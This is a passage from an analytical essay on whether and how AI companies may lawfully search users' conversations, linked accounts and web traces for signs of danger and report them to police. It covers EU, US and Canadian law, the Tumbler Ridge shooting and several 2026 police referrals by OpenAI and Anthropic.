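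A year of someone's conversations will nearly always contain something sensitive. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that if a company collects a set of data together, the ban on processing sensitive data applies as soon as the set contains one sensitive item. Taken literally, that would threaten chatbots as well as searches, since even a question about migraines reveals something about health. It is unclear whether courts would go that far. A company can reduce the risk by having software retrieve only the messages about viruses, so that no reviewer opens the rest.

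### Linked accounts

Some of the signals that link accounts come from the user's device. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a company needs consent to read information stored on a device unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for. This exception may not cover device fingerprints, which combine a device's settings to recognize it, because users asked for the chatbot's answers and not for a check on who else has used their laptop. The newcomer's card number doesn't raise this problem because she typed it in to pay.

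The company must also take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. Its belief that the newcomer is the banned user is personal data about her, even though it is a guess. The Court of Justice decided in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, and a moderator's comments on a user are much the same. The newcomer can therefore ask for a copy of the company's records about her and have a false link corrected. The company may withhold details that would expose the other account holder, so she could learn that it had linked her to a banned account but not whose account it was.

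When people use another firm's app, the app maker usually decides why their data is processed, and the AI company acts on the app maker's instructions. But if the AI company investigates one of those users for its own purposes, it becomes fully legally responsible for that investigation. It then needs its own legal ground, even though it may have no direct way to inform the user.

### External traces

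The GDPR still covers personal data that anyone can read on the web. The leading case on adding outside data to an account is *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. In 2019, Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining its users' data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and other companies' websites and apps unless the users consented. Meta argued, among other things, that it used the data to keep its network secure. The Court of Justice accepted that security could be a legitimate interest, but told the German court to check whether Meta needed data from outside Facebook to keep the network secure.

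An AI company would have to show the same thing before searching the web for information about the virologist. It could probably justify looking at her institute's staff page to check a job she had mentioned. Reading ten years of her social media posts would be much harder to justify, given how little the US government learned from visa applicants' posts.

The court also held that a company like Meta can't claim a wish to help the police prevent or prosecute crime as its legitimate interest, because that is unrelated to its business. An AI company can make the good reply that its own product could help the attacker. This reply works when the company is deciding whether to help a user, but it is weaker when the company has already refused and keeps searching only to learn who the person is.

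The ban on using sensitive data has an exception for facts that people have manifestly made public themselves. It might cover the virologist's forum post about her depression, but not a friend's post about it. In *Schrems v Meta*, the campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public discussion. The court held that this didn't entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation obtained outside its platform. A moderator that finds one public post about an illness cannot treat it as permission to look for more.

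The rules are even stricter for data about criminal convictions and offences, which a private company may process only under official control or where EU or national law authorizes it, with safeguards. An "adverse media" search like the one Persona offers is designed to find such data, so a company that ran one on ordinary users would need a law that allows it. It is less clear whether a moderator's own suspicion of a crime counts as offence data.

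A company that gets data about a person from another source, such as a web search, must generally tell that person within a month what it collected, why and from where. One exception applies if telling the person would seriously impair the purpose of the search, as it might if the user were planning an attack. The company must still protect the person's interests, for example by publishing a general description of such searches. The exception is hard to rely on once the company has cleared the virologist, because telling her about the search can no longer help an attacker.

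### When software makes the decision

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

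A delayed answer or a single refusal probably doesn't affect someone significantly enough for the right to apply, but closing an account that a researcher depends on for her work might. In 2023 a Dutch appeals court applied the right to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. The drivers had lost their income, though, and most people banned from a chatbot lose much less.

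A company can't always avoid the rule on automated decisions by having a person make the final decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German lender refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would have no protection against the step that determined the result.

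In moderation, the same company usually runs the model that rates a user and employs the reviewer who acts on the rating, so the facts differ from those in the court's case. But the court's reasoning applies equally when a reviewer nearly always accepts the rating. Anthropic closed about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. Staff can hardly have considered each one carefully, so software very probably decided many of the closures. Most of the accounts may have been fake, and many users live outside the EU, but any real person in the EU who suffered a significant loss could invoke the right.

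That person could also ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman had been denied a cheap phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. An AI company worried about revealing its triggers to attackers could use the same procedure.

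### Rules on moderation and crime prediction

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, regulates services that carry or store other people's content. It forbids governments to impose a general duty on these services to monitor what users store or to look for illegal activity, but it doesn't forbid voluntary monitoring. A service doesn't lose its protection from liability for users' content just because it investigates in good faith.

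The Act gives users some procedural rights. When a service that hosts content restricts a user, it must tell them why, including the facts it relied on and whether software was involved. Online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, must also let people complain for free for at least six months, and may not leave the complaints entirely to software. Users can then take the dispute to an independent body. Very small firms are exempt from the complaint rules.

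Nobody has fully settled how much of this applies to a chatbot. Anthropic accepts that some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act and others don't. Its overview mentions blocking illegal links in web search results, much as a search engine does. A private conversation isn't spread to the public, so if Anthropic closes the virologist's account over one, she may have no right under the Act to appeal. She could have a stronger case if she had published the conversation through a sharing feature.

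Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The man's message saying he would kill his former manager is such a fact, although he may have written it for his thriller. A model that rated the virologist dangerous because of her employer, nationality and temperament would come much closer to what the Act forbids.

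The ban's wording isn't limited to the police. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply it to private companies mainly when they act for the police or have a legal duty to assess the risk of crime. The guidelines don't apply it to a company that profiles customers to protect its own business and predicts crimes only incidentally. An AI company can argue that its screening is of this permitted kind, but that argument would be hard to make for a system built specifically to find future murderers.

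### Changes under negotiation

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, the ePrivacy rules and the AI Act in November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. Member states agreed their position on the data rules on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a German news page on the package, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

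The Commission wanted the GDPR to specify that data isn't personal for a company that can't reasonably identify the person behind it. That would have made it easier for OpenAI to argue that the GDPR doesn't cover a history attached to a safety identifier, the scrambled string that stands for a user of another firm's app. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states rejected this change and would keep the present definition while adding standards for pseudonymous data. The question would remain open under that definition, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that pseudonymous data isn't always personal for everyone who receives it.

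The Commission also proposed making it easier to rely on legitimate interests when operating an AI system and relaxing the limits on automated decisions needed for a contract. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, criticizes the member states' position for weakening data protection and opening personal data to AI training. Irish minister Helen McEntee, quoted in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), said the position would maintain "high standards for data privacy". Training and screening are different purposes, so a company couldn't use a new permission for one to justify the other.

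Temporary EU rules from 2021 also let messaging services scan private messages for child sexual abuse material, despite the ePrivacy Directive's protection of confidential communications. The rules did not permit scanning for murder plots or bioweapons. An extension agreed in 2024 ran until 3 April 2026, and a service that scans after that date needs a further extension or another legal basis. The rules matter little for most AI moderation because they cover messages between people, not between a person and a model, though a group chat that includes a chatbot could be different.

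### The United States

American federal law has no equivalent of the GDPR. The main statute on stored messages, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, makes it a crime to break into a communications service and read what it stores, but exempts access that the provider authorizes. It also restricts when a provider may give the contents to others, including the police. So the Act mostly protects the virologist's conversations from outsiders and doesn't stop the company from reading all of them.

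Microsoft used this freedom in 2012, when it searched a blogger's Hotmail account without a court order to find out who had leaked its software to the blogger. When the search became public in 2014, Microsoft said its terms of service allowed it, but after heavy criticism from customers it promised to hand such cases to the police in future. The law hadn't changed, so other companies were still free to make such searches themselves.

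Wiretapping laws also do little to limit a company when someone uses its chatbot directly, because the company is a party to the conversation. Federal law lets a party record a conversation. California and some other states require everyone's consent, but a company can ask for that in its terms of service. The law is less certain when the chatbot is part of another firm's app. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called businesses such as Verizon sued Google for using AI tools to listen in. A federal judge let the case continue because Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, which made it look more like an eavesdropper than a tool of the business. An AI company that reads an app's conversations for its own investigations could face a similar claim.

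The most important limits on searching linked accounts and account histories are often the company's own promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, so it could act against a company that promised not to read old conversations and then read them. Vague promises carry less legal risk for the company. California also requires that a business's use of personal information be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. The state's new rules on automated decisions cover matters such as jobs, loans and housing, but not access to a chatbot.

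Privacy law protects people even less from searches of the public web. California's privacy law excludes most information that people have made publicly available. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that collecting data from public profiles probably didn't violate the main federal law against hacking, although hiQ later lost on a claim that it broke LinkedIn's terms. Looking up one customer by hand is much milder than what hiQ did. A company that buys a background report on a user may have to follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people dispute errors and requires notice when a report counts against them. Whether the Act applies depends on what the report is for, and courts may decide that it doesn't cover access to a chatbot.

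### What the Canadian commissioners found

On 6 May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of a three-year investigation into whether OpenAI had lawfully collected and used personal information to build and run the models behind ChatGPT. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the commissioners focused on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT used when the investigation began.

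In the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), investigators tested ChatGPT and interviewed OpenAI employees. OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security and confidentiality, so they relied heavily on what the company told them.

The Canadian privacy commissioners accepted that OpenAI had a legitimate reason to develop ChatGPT but found that it had collected far too much from the web, including social media and discussion forums. They considered its use of customers' conversations for training proportionate, because OpenAI had used only a small part of them, separated them from users' accounts and filtered out some identifying details. But the federal, British Columbia and Alberta commissioners found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, since the conversations could be sensitive and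 users wouldn't have expected this use.

The commissioners did not decide whether OpenAI may search its users for signs of danger. OpenAI told them it used conversations to run, analyse and improve its services and to carry out business transfers. It didn't list safety monitoring as a separate purpose. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada strongly encouraged the company to have "robust measures" against misuse of ChatGPT. That supports some kind of screening but doesn't establish how far a moderator may look.

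The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had made this question urgent three months earlier. The shooter got around OpenAI's ban with a second account, according to paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026). Philippe Dufresne, the federal commissioner, called the duty to tell the authorities about such risks "a separate issue" that Parliament might take up. The second account is the best argument for level 4 searches, because a ban does little if the moderator can't recognize a banned person who returns.

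The findings on training still suggest how the commissioners might assess a search. They considered how sensitive the information was, whether OpenAI had a legitimate need, whether its method worked, whether a less intrusive method would have worked and whether the harm to privacy was proportionate. OpenAI argued that training wasn't intrusive partly because it didn't aim to learn about particular private individuals or build profiles of them. A moderator investigating the virologist does both. It also can't use the safeguard of separating conversations from accounts, because it is investigating what one account holder has been doing. But it can limit its search to a few people and messages, whereas OpenAI collected data on millions of people.

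The commissioners also rejected the idea that anyone may use whatever is on the open web. Canadian law lets companies use "publicly available" information without consent, but regulations define that term narrowly, and much "publicly accessible" information doesn't qualify. In British Columbia and Alberta, a company can sometimes treat people as having consented if they voluntarily gave it information for a purpose. This rule arguably covers an ordinary safety check of a request that a user types. The company couldn't rely on it to read the virologist's posts on other websites, because she never gave the company those posts.

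The company would probably rely on an exception for investigations instead. The federal statute lets a company collect information without consent to investigate a breach of an agreement or a law, if asking first would make the information unavailable or unreliable and the collection is reasonable for that purpose. A moderator could use this exception to check whether the newcomer is evading a ban. Using it on the virologist would be harder because nothing suggests she has broken any agreement. Federal law also permits the use of personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, which could cover reading the second user's recent messages. The commissioners' report dealt with training, so it did not apply either exception to AI moderators.

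The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* shows that the results differed by jurisdiction. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved because OpenAI had improved its safeguards and promised more changes. British Columbia and Alberta considered it unresolved, as did Quebec on the issue of consent. British Columbia's regulator, OIPC BC, says OpenAI won't comply with the province's privacy statute even if the company does everything it promised. The regulator calls the statute "fundamentally incompatible" with how large language models work and has asked the provincial government to reform the law.

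Quebec also has a rule on automated decisions that could help a banned user. A company there must tell people when software alone has made a decision about them. On request, it must give the main reasons and let them put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, the rule applies even when the decision's effects are minor.

British Columbia is conducting a separate investigation into OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge. Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that the regulator had asked about OpenAI's policies, practices and applications' interactions with the shooter. After OpenAI did not comply, the regulator opened the investigation in June and ordered the company in September to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigation concerns how ChatGPT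 uses personal information in its answers and whether those answers might influence behaviour, so it may not settle what a moderator can search either. The requested information could still show what OpenAI's reviewers looked at before they closed the account.

The table gives the main legal requirement at each level. For the United States, it covers federal law unless it mentions the states.

| Level of search | European Union | United States | Canada |
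|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Must pass the legitimate interests test, usually easily | Company may read it | Purpose must be appropriate; users probably expect a check |
| 2. Conversation | Same test, with stricter rules for sensitive data | Company may read it | Same, but sensitive content may require express consent |
| 3. Account history | Purpose stated in advance; only relevant messages | Company may read it, subject to its promises and state law | Must be necessary and proportionate, with consent or an exception |
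| 4. Linked accounts | Often consent to read device data; right to correct a false link | Few limits beyond promises and state law | Consent, or the exception for investigations |
| 5. External traces | Notice, usually within a month; strict limits on sensitive and offence data | Few limits on public pages; bought reports may be regulated | Being online isn't enough; consent or an exception |

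## When may a company report what it finds to the police?

Searching a user's account is a more serious step if the result could bring the police to the user's door. In the earlier example of a million users, helping a flagged user without a search had an expected harm of 18, and a search wrongly confirmed the moderator's suspicion of 5% of innocent people. If each of these mistakes leads only to a refusal, which does 20 units of harm to an innocent user, they add about 1 to the expected harm of searching. If each leads to a police visit that does 50 times as much harm as a refusal, they add about 50, and searching does more harm than helping without a search.

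A company can avoid this result by responding to weak findings with a refusal and calling the police only on strong ones. Even then, a reviewer can't know beforehand what a search will turn up, so the possibility of a police referral is a reason to require stronger grounds before searching the account.

It is also a reason to read enough before calling the police. If the man who typed that he would kill his former manager is writing a thriller, his earlier messages may show it. A company that reported him because of that one sentence would send officers to question him about a line of fiction.

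### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose messages referred to gun violence, and human reviewers examined it. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to doc.surf, an encyclopedia site. They decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* gives the company's test for a referral as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI says it found no credible and imminent planning.

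On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI then contacted the Canadian police. Once the shooter's name was public, the company discovered the shooter's second ChatGPT account, which it also gave to the police. OpenAI already had a system for recognizing banned users who return, but it had missed the shooter.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa after The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake." The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly.

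OpenAI replied on 26 February. In *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*, O'Leary (2026) wrote that the company had adopted the more flexible referral criteria and the expert help described earlier. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which its software flags violence. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today".

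That last statement is weaker evidence than it seems that the process has improved, because the people who made it already knew what the user went on to do. OpenAI could test the new criteria fairly by mixing the shooter's conversations with similar ones from 2025 that led to nothing, and giving them to reviewers who didn't recognize the case. The letter doesn't include results from such a test, which would show whether the reviewers picked out the shooter and how many other people they would have reported.

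According to the letter, OpenAI worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so some of the changes may have come before the shooting. If they did, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence, and might have found this one in time. The letter doesn't mention OpenAI rechecking those accounts.

### What could a deeper search have shown?

O'Leary says the decision in June 2025 rested on "what we could see at that time", but doesn't say how much of the account the reviewers read. If they read only the flagged conversations, the rest of the history might have contained a target or a date, or just more of the same ambiguous material. OpenAI had not given the chat logs to the public or the Canadian government when BetaKit reported on the case, so outsiders couldn't tell which.

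A search for linked accounts would have found the second account only if it already existed. The letter discusses it alongside banned users who open new accounts, which suggests that it came later. In that case, a more thorough search in June would not have helped, but continuing to check for the banned user's return might have. A company has good grounds for such checks after a ban for violence, since it is looking for one person for a specific reason and doesn't have to read other users' conversations.

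The traces a user leaves outside the company's service are the least promising source of evidence, because officials rarely found threats in visa applicants' posts. The police can consult records that no company can search, such as earlier emergency calls to an address or a person's access to guns. A company can therefore refer a case early instead of searching further itself. This may not better protect the user's privacy, because the police can learn more than the company and do more with what they learn.

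Judging the decision in hindsight also leaves out the people who wrote similar things and harmed nobody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 accounts a year alarm OpenAI's reviewers as much as this one did, and that one belongs to someone who will kill eight people. If the company reports them all and a police visit prevents such an attack half the time, reporting saves four lives a year on average, and police also visit 999 people who would not have attacked anyone. Many people would accept that, but far fewer would if saving the same four lives required reporting 100,000 accounts, particularly since some police visits to frightened or mentally ill people end badly.

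Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that OpenAI's approach "sounds quite reasonable" from what he had heard. He thought it would have been good to report the shooter, but that this was clear only in hindsight. He objected that ministers should not have to call in executives to learn the company's policy.

### A joke and a diary

Two referrals by Anthropic in 2026 show the opposite risk. On a Friday in August, a Claude user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and, the following Tuesday, told the San Francisco police that he intended to kill its employees. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) takes these details from The San Francisco Standard, a local news site that obtained the police report. The man told the Standard he had been joking.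 By 4 September, police had not arrested him and prosecutors had not charged him.

The delay is hard to reconcile with an emergency. If Anthropic thought the man might attack at any moment, more than three days was too long to wait. If it didn't, it had time to look for signs that he was joking. Perhaps nobody reviewed the messages until after the weekend.

Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* adds that the company gave police no transcripts. This disclosed less about the user, but officers had to rely on Anthropic's interpretation of messages they couldn't read. Sending the threatening messages and the exchange around them would have let the police judge the tone themselves without exposing the rest of his account.

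Anthropic was also judging a threat against itself. Anyone who receives a death threat may call the police, and nobody expects them to be neutral. Brinsa notes that within days, guards at the company's offices had to stop a visitor who was threatening the death of one of its executives. But a threatened company has a strong motive to report doubtful cases, so it would do well to have someone outside the threatened team review them.

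The second case began before dawn on 26 September, when a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and the company's reviewers reported them. MACCUS's *Florida woman uses Claude as her diary* (2026), a marketing agency's summary of the news coverage, says that the report went to the FBI, which told the sheriff. Deputies arrested the woman at home on 30 September. She admitted writing the messages but said she used Claude like a diary, and she denied owning a gun or meaning to act. Deputies seized no weapon.

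*You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026) reports that court records list a felony for that day. But an arrest charge is only the first step, and prosecutors had not formally charged her by 8 October. She has pleaded not guilty, and the court scheduled her arraignment for 2 November.

Her case may depend on whether a diary entry can be a threat. Thubron (2026), in *Florida woman used Claude as a diary*, explains that the Florida statute covers a written threat only if the writer sends it in a way that lets another person view it. The free-speech scholar Eugene Volokh, whom MACCUS quotes, doubts that the case will succeed. Florida appeals courts have required proof that the writer meant to threaten someone or knew that the message would be taken as a threat, and Volokh thinks most people assume that only the machine is reading.

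The US Constitution sets a similar minimum. *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech* (Birnholtz and Kugler, 2026) explains that in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the words as threatening violence. Publicity about human reviewers could make this easier to prove, because a user who knows that staff may read a threat has more reason to expect it to alarm someone.

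A good test of Anthropic's decision to report her is whether its reviewers had good reason, from what they had read, to think that she might carry out the attack. She had named a target and claimed to have a weapon, which is more than OpenAI says it found in the Tumbler Ridge account. Her arrest doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right, and neither would a failed prosecution. A court has to decide whether she committed a crime, but the company had to decide whether she was dangerous, which she could be without having broken any law yet.

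### Other reports, and the missing count

OpenAI had stronger grounds when it reported a Florida man to the FBI in August 2026. He had repeatedly described plans to kill his former girlfriend, according to an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). Berrien quotes him in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* as writing that he would do it "by the end of this month". Police arrested him after OpenAI's report. With an intended victim, a deadline and repeated planning, the case closely resembles that of the second invented user, except that the planning makes fiction or a passing outburst less likely.

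Anthropic's users have come to police attention at least twice more. In San Antonio, Texas, police arrested a 22-year-old man on 29 August over messages threatening children at an elementary school. Investigators date the messages to 11 August. In December, Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* described a man in South Korea who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic gave his messages and data to the FBI, and South Korean police visited him but found no dangerous materials.

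These are only the cases that reporters heard about, so they may overrepresent dramatic mistakes and arrests and leave out reports that police quietly dismissed. Anthropic publishes a count of the government requests it receives, but this count leaves out reports the company makes on its own initiative, according to the news site Tom's Hardware, quoted in *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (BeauHD, 2026). It does count the child-abuse material it reports, which came to 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025. Anthropic could also publish the number of threats it refers to police without revealing anything about how it detects them.

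### What American law permits and requires

The Stored Communications Act limits when a provider may give messages to the police, but it makes an exception for emergencies. A provider may disclose messages related to an emergency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. If the Act covers chatbots, OpenAI could tell the police about the man who threatened his former manager, but this exception wouldn't cover an old conversation about his divorce.

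The exception permits a report but does not require one, and it protects a company that reports in "good faith" but turns out to be wrong, so most of the decision is left to the company. Anthropic's privacy policy is broader and allows disclosure to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property". A threat to burn down an empty warehouse would fit the policy but might not fit the emergency exception. If it did not, the company would need another exception, such as the user's consent, and it is doubtful that accepting the terms of service counts as consent.

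An ambiguous grant application suggests no immediate danger, so a company would struggle to justify sending the virologist's messages to the FBI under the emergency exception. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its misuse investigations with authorities "where appropriate", but doesn't define the phrase. Anthropic can describe a method of evading its safeguards without identifying any scientist. Naming the virologist to the authorities would expose her to an investigation, so the company would need much better evidence to do that.

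Child sexual abuse is the main exception to this discretion. Federal law requires online providers to report apparent abuse material to the national clearing house as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence.

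Under the same statute, providers must report the material they find, but they don't have to monitor users or search for it. This helps prosecutors, because if the law forced providers to search, the Fourth Amendment could apply to those searches.

The duty to report abuse images is a poor model for threats in one respect. Abuse images are usually illegal whatever the sender meant, and software can match many of them to known files. A sentence about killing someone may be a plan, a joke or a line of dialogue, so a company required to report every apparent threat would have to judge what the sender meant, which it often doesn't have to do with images.

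### Canada and Europe

Canada's federal privacy statute gives a company two main ways to report a user without the user's consent. It may give information to a government institution, on its own initiative, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. It may also disclose information to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security, but it must then tell the user in writing without delay.

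Either exception could have covered a referral to the police in June 2025 if OpenAI had believed that the user was about to attack, but neither required one. OpenAI's own policy required an imminent risk, whereas the first exception arguably allowed the company to report a less imminent crime if it had reasonable grounds.

On 10 June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* calls it the first Canadian bill to impose direct safety duties on AI chatbots. The centre had tested four popular chatbots, and about one in three of its attacks got the chatbot to produce or help produce harmful content. The audit's summary of the bill covers product safety but doesn't mention reporting users to the police. Making a chatbot safer is a different obligation from reporting its users, because a chatbot's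 refusal to help plan a shooting doesn't warn anyone about the person who asked.

The European Union already has a broader reporting duty. Under the Digital Services Act, a service that stores users' content must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that is likely to happen. Suspicion is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". If this duty had applied to the Tumbler Ridge account, a debate among a dozen employees about calling the police would have been strong evidence that the company suspected such a crime.

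How far the Act covers private conversations with a chatbot is unsettled. According to its preamble, the Act gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes. As in the American law on child abuse, a company's duty to report what it knows doesn't authorize it to search for more.

### A duty to warn

Supporters of a reporting duty can point to a rule for psychotherapists. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. Campus police detained the student at the psychologist's request, but found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and about two months later he killed her.

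Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The duty arises when a therapist recognizes the danger, or should have recognized it by the standards of the profession. Depending on the circumstances, the therapist may have to warn the victim, tell the police or take other reasonable steps.

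The argument applies most easily to AI companies when a reviewer has read a clear threat. The former manager doesn't know that he is in danger, and the company may be the only party that does besides the man threatening him. A short report could save his life. A legal duty would also make his safety depend less on which company's chatbot the man used.

A California lawsuit is testing part of this argument. A woman suing as Jane Doe says OpenAI's software deactivated her stalker's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her allegation that a human team reviewed the account the next day. The account contained a chat titled "Violence list expansion" and logs that named his targets. The reviewers restored his access and warned nobody, according to the complaint. She reported him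 to OpenAI in November. Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts, including assault with a deadly weapon (Hoodline, 2026). If her allegations are true, OpenAI didn't need to search further, because its reviewers already had the targets' names.

A therapist has met the patient, can ask questions and is trained to assess people, yet still often predicts violence wrongly. A reviewer knows far less about a user, and may have only a few pages of someone's conversation with a chatbot. The *Tarasoff* court also relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient, which is much stronger than the one between a chatbot company and a subscriber.

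Warning the victim directly could also require another search. If the man typed only his manager's first name, the company would have to find out where he had worked and who had supervised him. It would be investigating the manager, who never agreed to its terms, and might alarm the wrong person. The police are better placed to do this, although *Tarasoff* shows that telling them doesn't always protect the victim.

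The strongest objection to a duty to report is that people may stop confiding in anyone who has to report them. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* predicted that patients would avoid treatment and that violence would increase. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states that adopted mandatory duties to warn at different times, and estimated that the duties raised homicides by 5%. Other differences between the states could affect the estimate, and it concerns therapists, not chatbots. Still, some people tell chatbots about violent thoughts, and a calm reply that points them to help may do more good than silence.

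A duty would also push companies to report too much if they were penalized only for the dangers they missed. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge, while users whom a company reports in good faith are unlikely to win damages. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has some sympathy for Anthropic because of this liability, and expects AI companies to face more pressure to "over-disclose" as they become more hated, even when they know that some of the people they report are harmless. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, says police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people tell chatbots, including messages from people with mental health problems.

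A law's effect on searches would depend on how it defines knowledge. If a company were liable for threats it should have known about, as therapists were under *Tarasoff*, it would have reason to read everyone's history to avoid missing one. The law firm Jones Walker says courts have been wary of duties that would require such pervasive monitoring. If a company were liable only for threats its staff had read, it could protect itself by having them read less. The law on child abuse could also encourage companies to look less, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both look for abuse images voluntarily, so a duty limited to actual knowledge doesn't necessarily make companies stop looking.

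California's legislature later narrowed the therapists' duty to cases where the patient has told the therapist of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A similar rule for AI companies would be the easiest to defend. It could apply once a human reviewer had read such a threat and found no sign in the surrounding conversation that it was fiction or a joke. It would probably cover the man who named his manager and a day, and the Florida man who planned to kill his former girlfriend, but it would not cover the virologist or the newcomer.

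A narrow duty to report might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, since OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning there. A duty broad enough to cover that account would also cover people who write about gun violence and never hurt anyone, and OpenAI has not said how many such people its reviewers see.

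## Do search powers spread beyond their first purpose?

Surveillance creep is the spread of a monitoring power beyond the purposes, people or data that first justified it. Officials who gained a power to deal with one danger start using it against a smaller one, or on people nobody originally had in mind. These changes often happen quietly. OpenAI, by contrast, told the Canadian government when it loosened its criteria for calling the police, so anyone who disliked the change could object.

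*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in what a data-processing system is supposed to do, which people can therefore dispute. Growth alone doesn't meet this definition, so a moderator can check twice as many requests for the same dangers without function creep. But if it starts checking for customers who might become competitors, its job has changed, and people should have had a chance to dispute that change first.

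A moderator's power to search could spread in four ways:

- **New purposes:** it opens accounts to find weapons developers, then to find people who share a subscription.
- **New people:** it investigates the virologist, then everyone at her institute.
- **New data:** it adds social media posts to a review that used to cover only conversations.
- **Lower thresholds:** it opens a year of history on a hint that once justified reading only the messages around a request.

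### British councils

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for covert surveillance by British public bodies, from the intelligence agencies to local councils. Councils could authorize their own staff to watch people secretly in order to prevent or detect crime.

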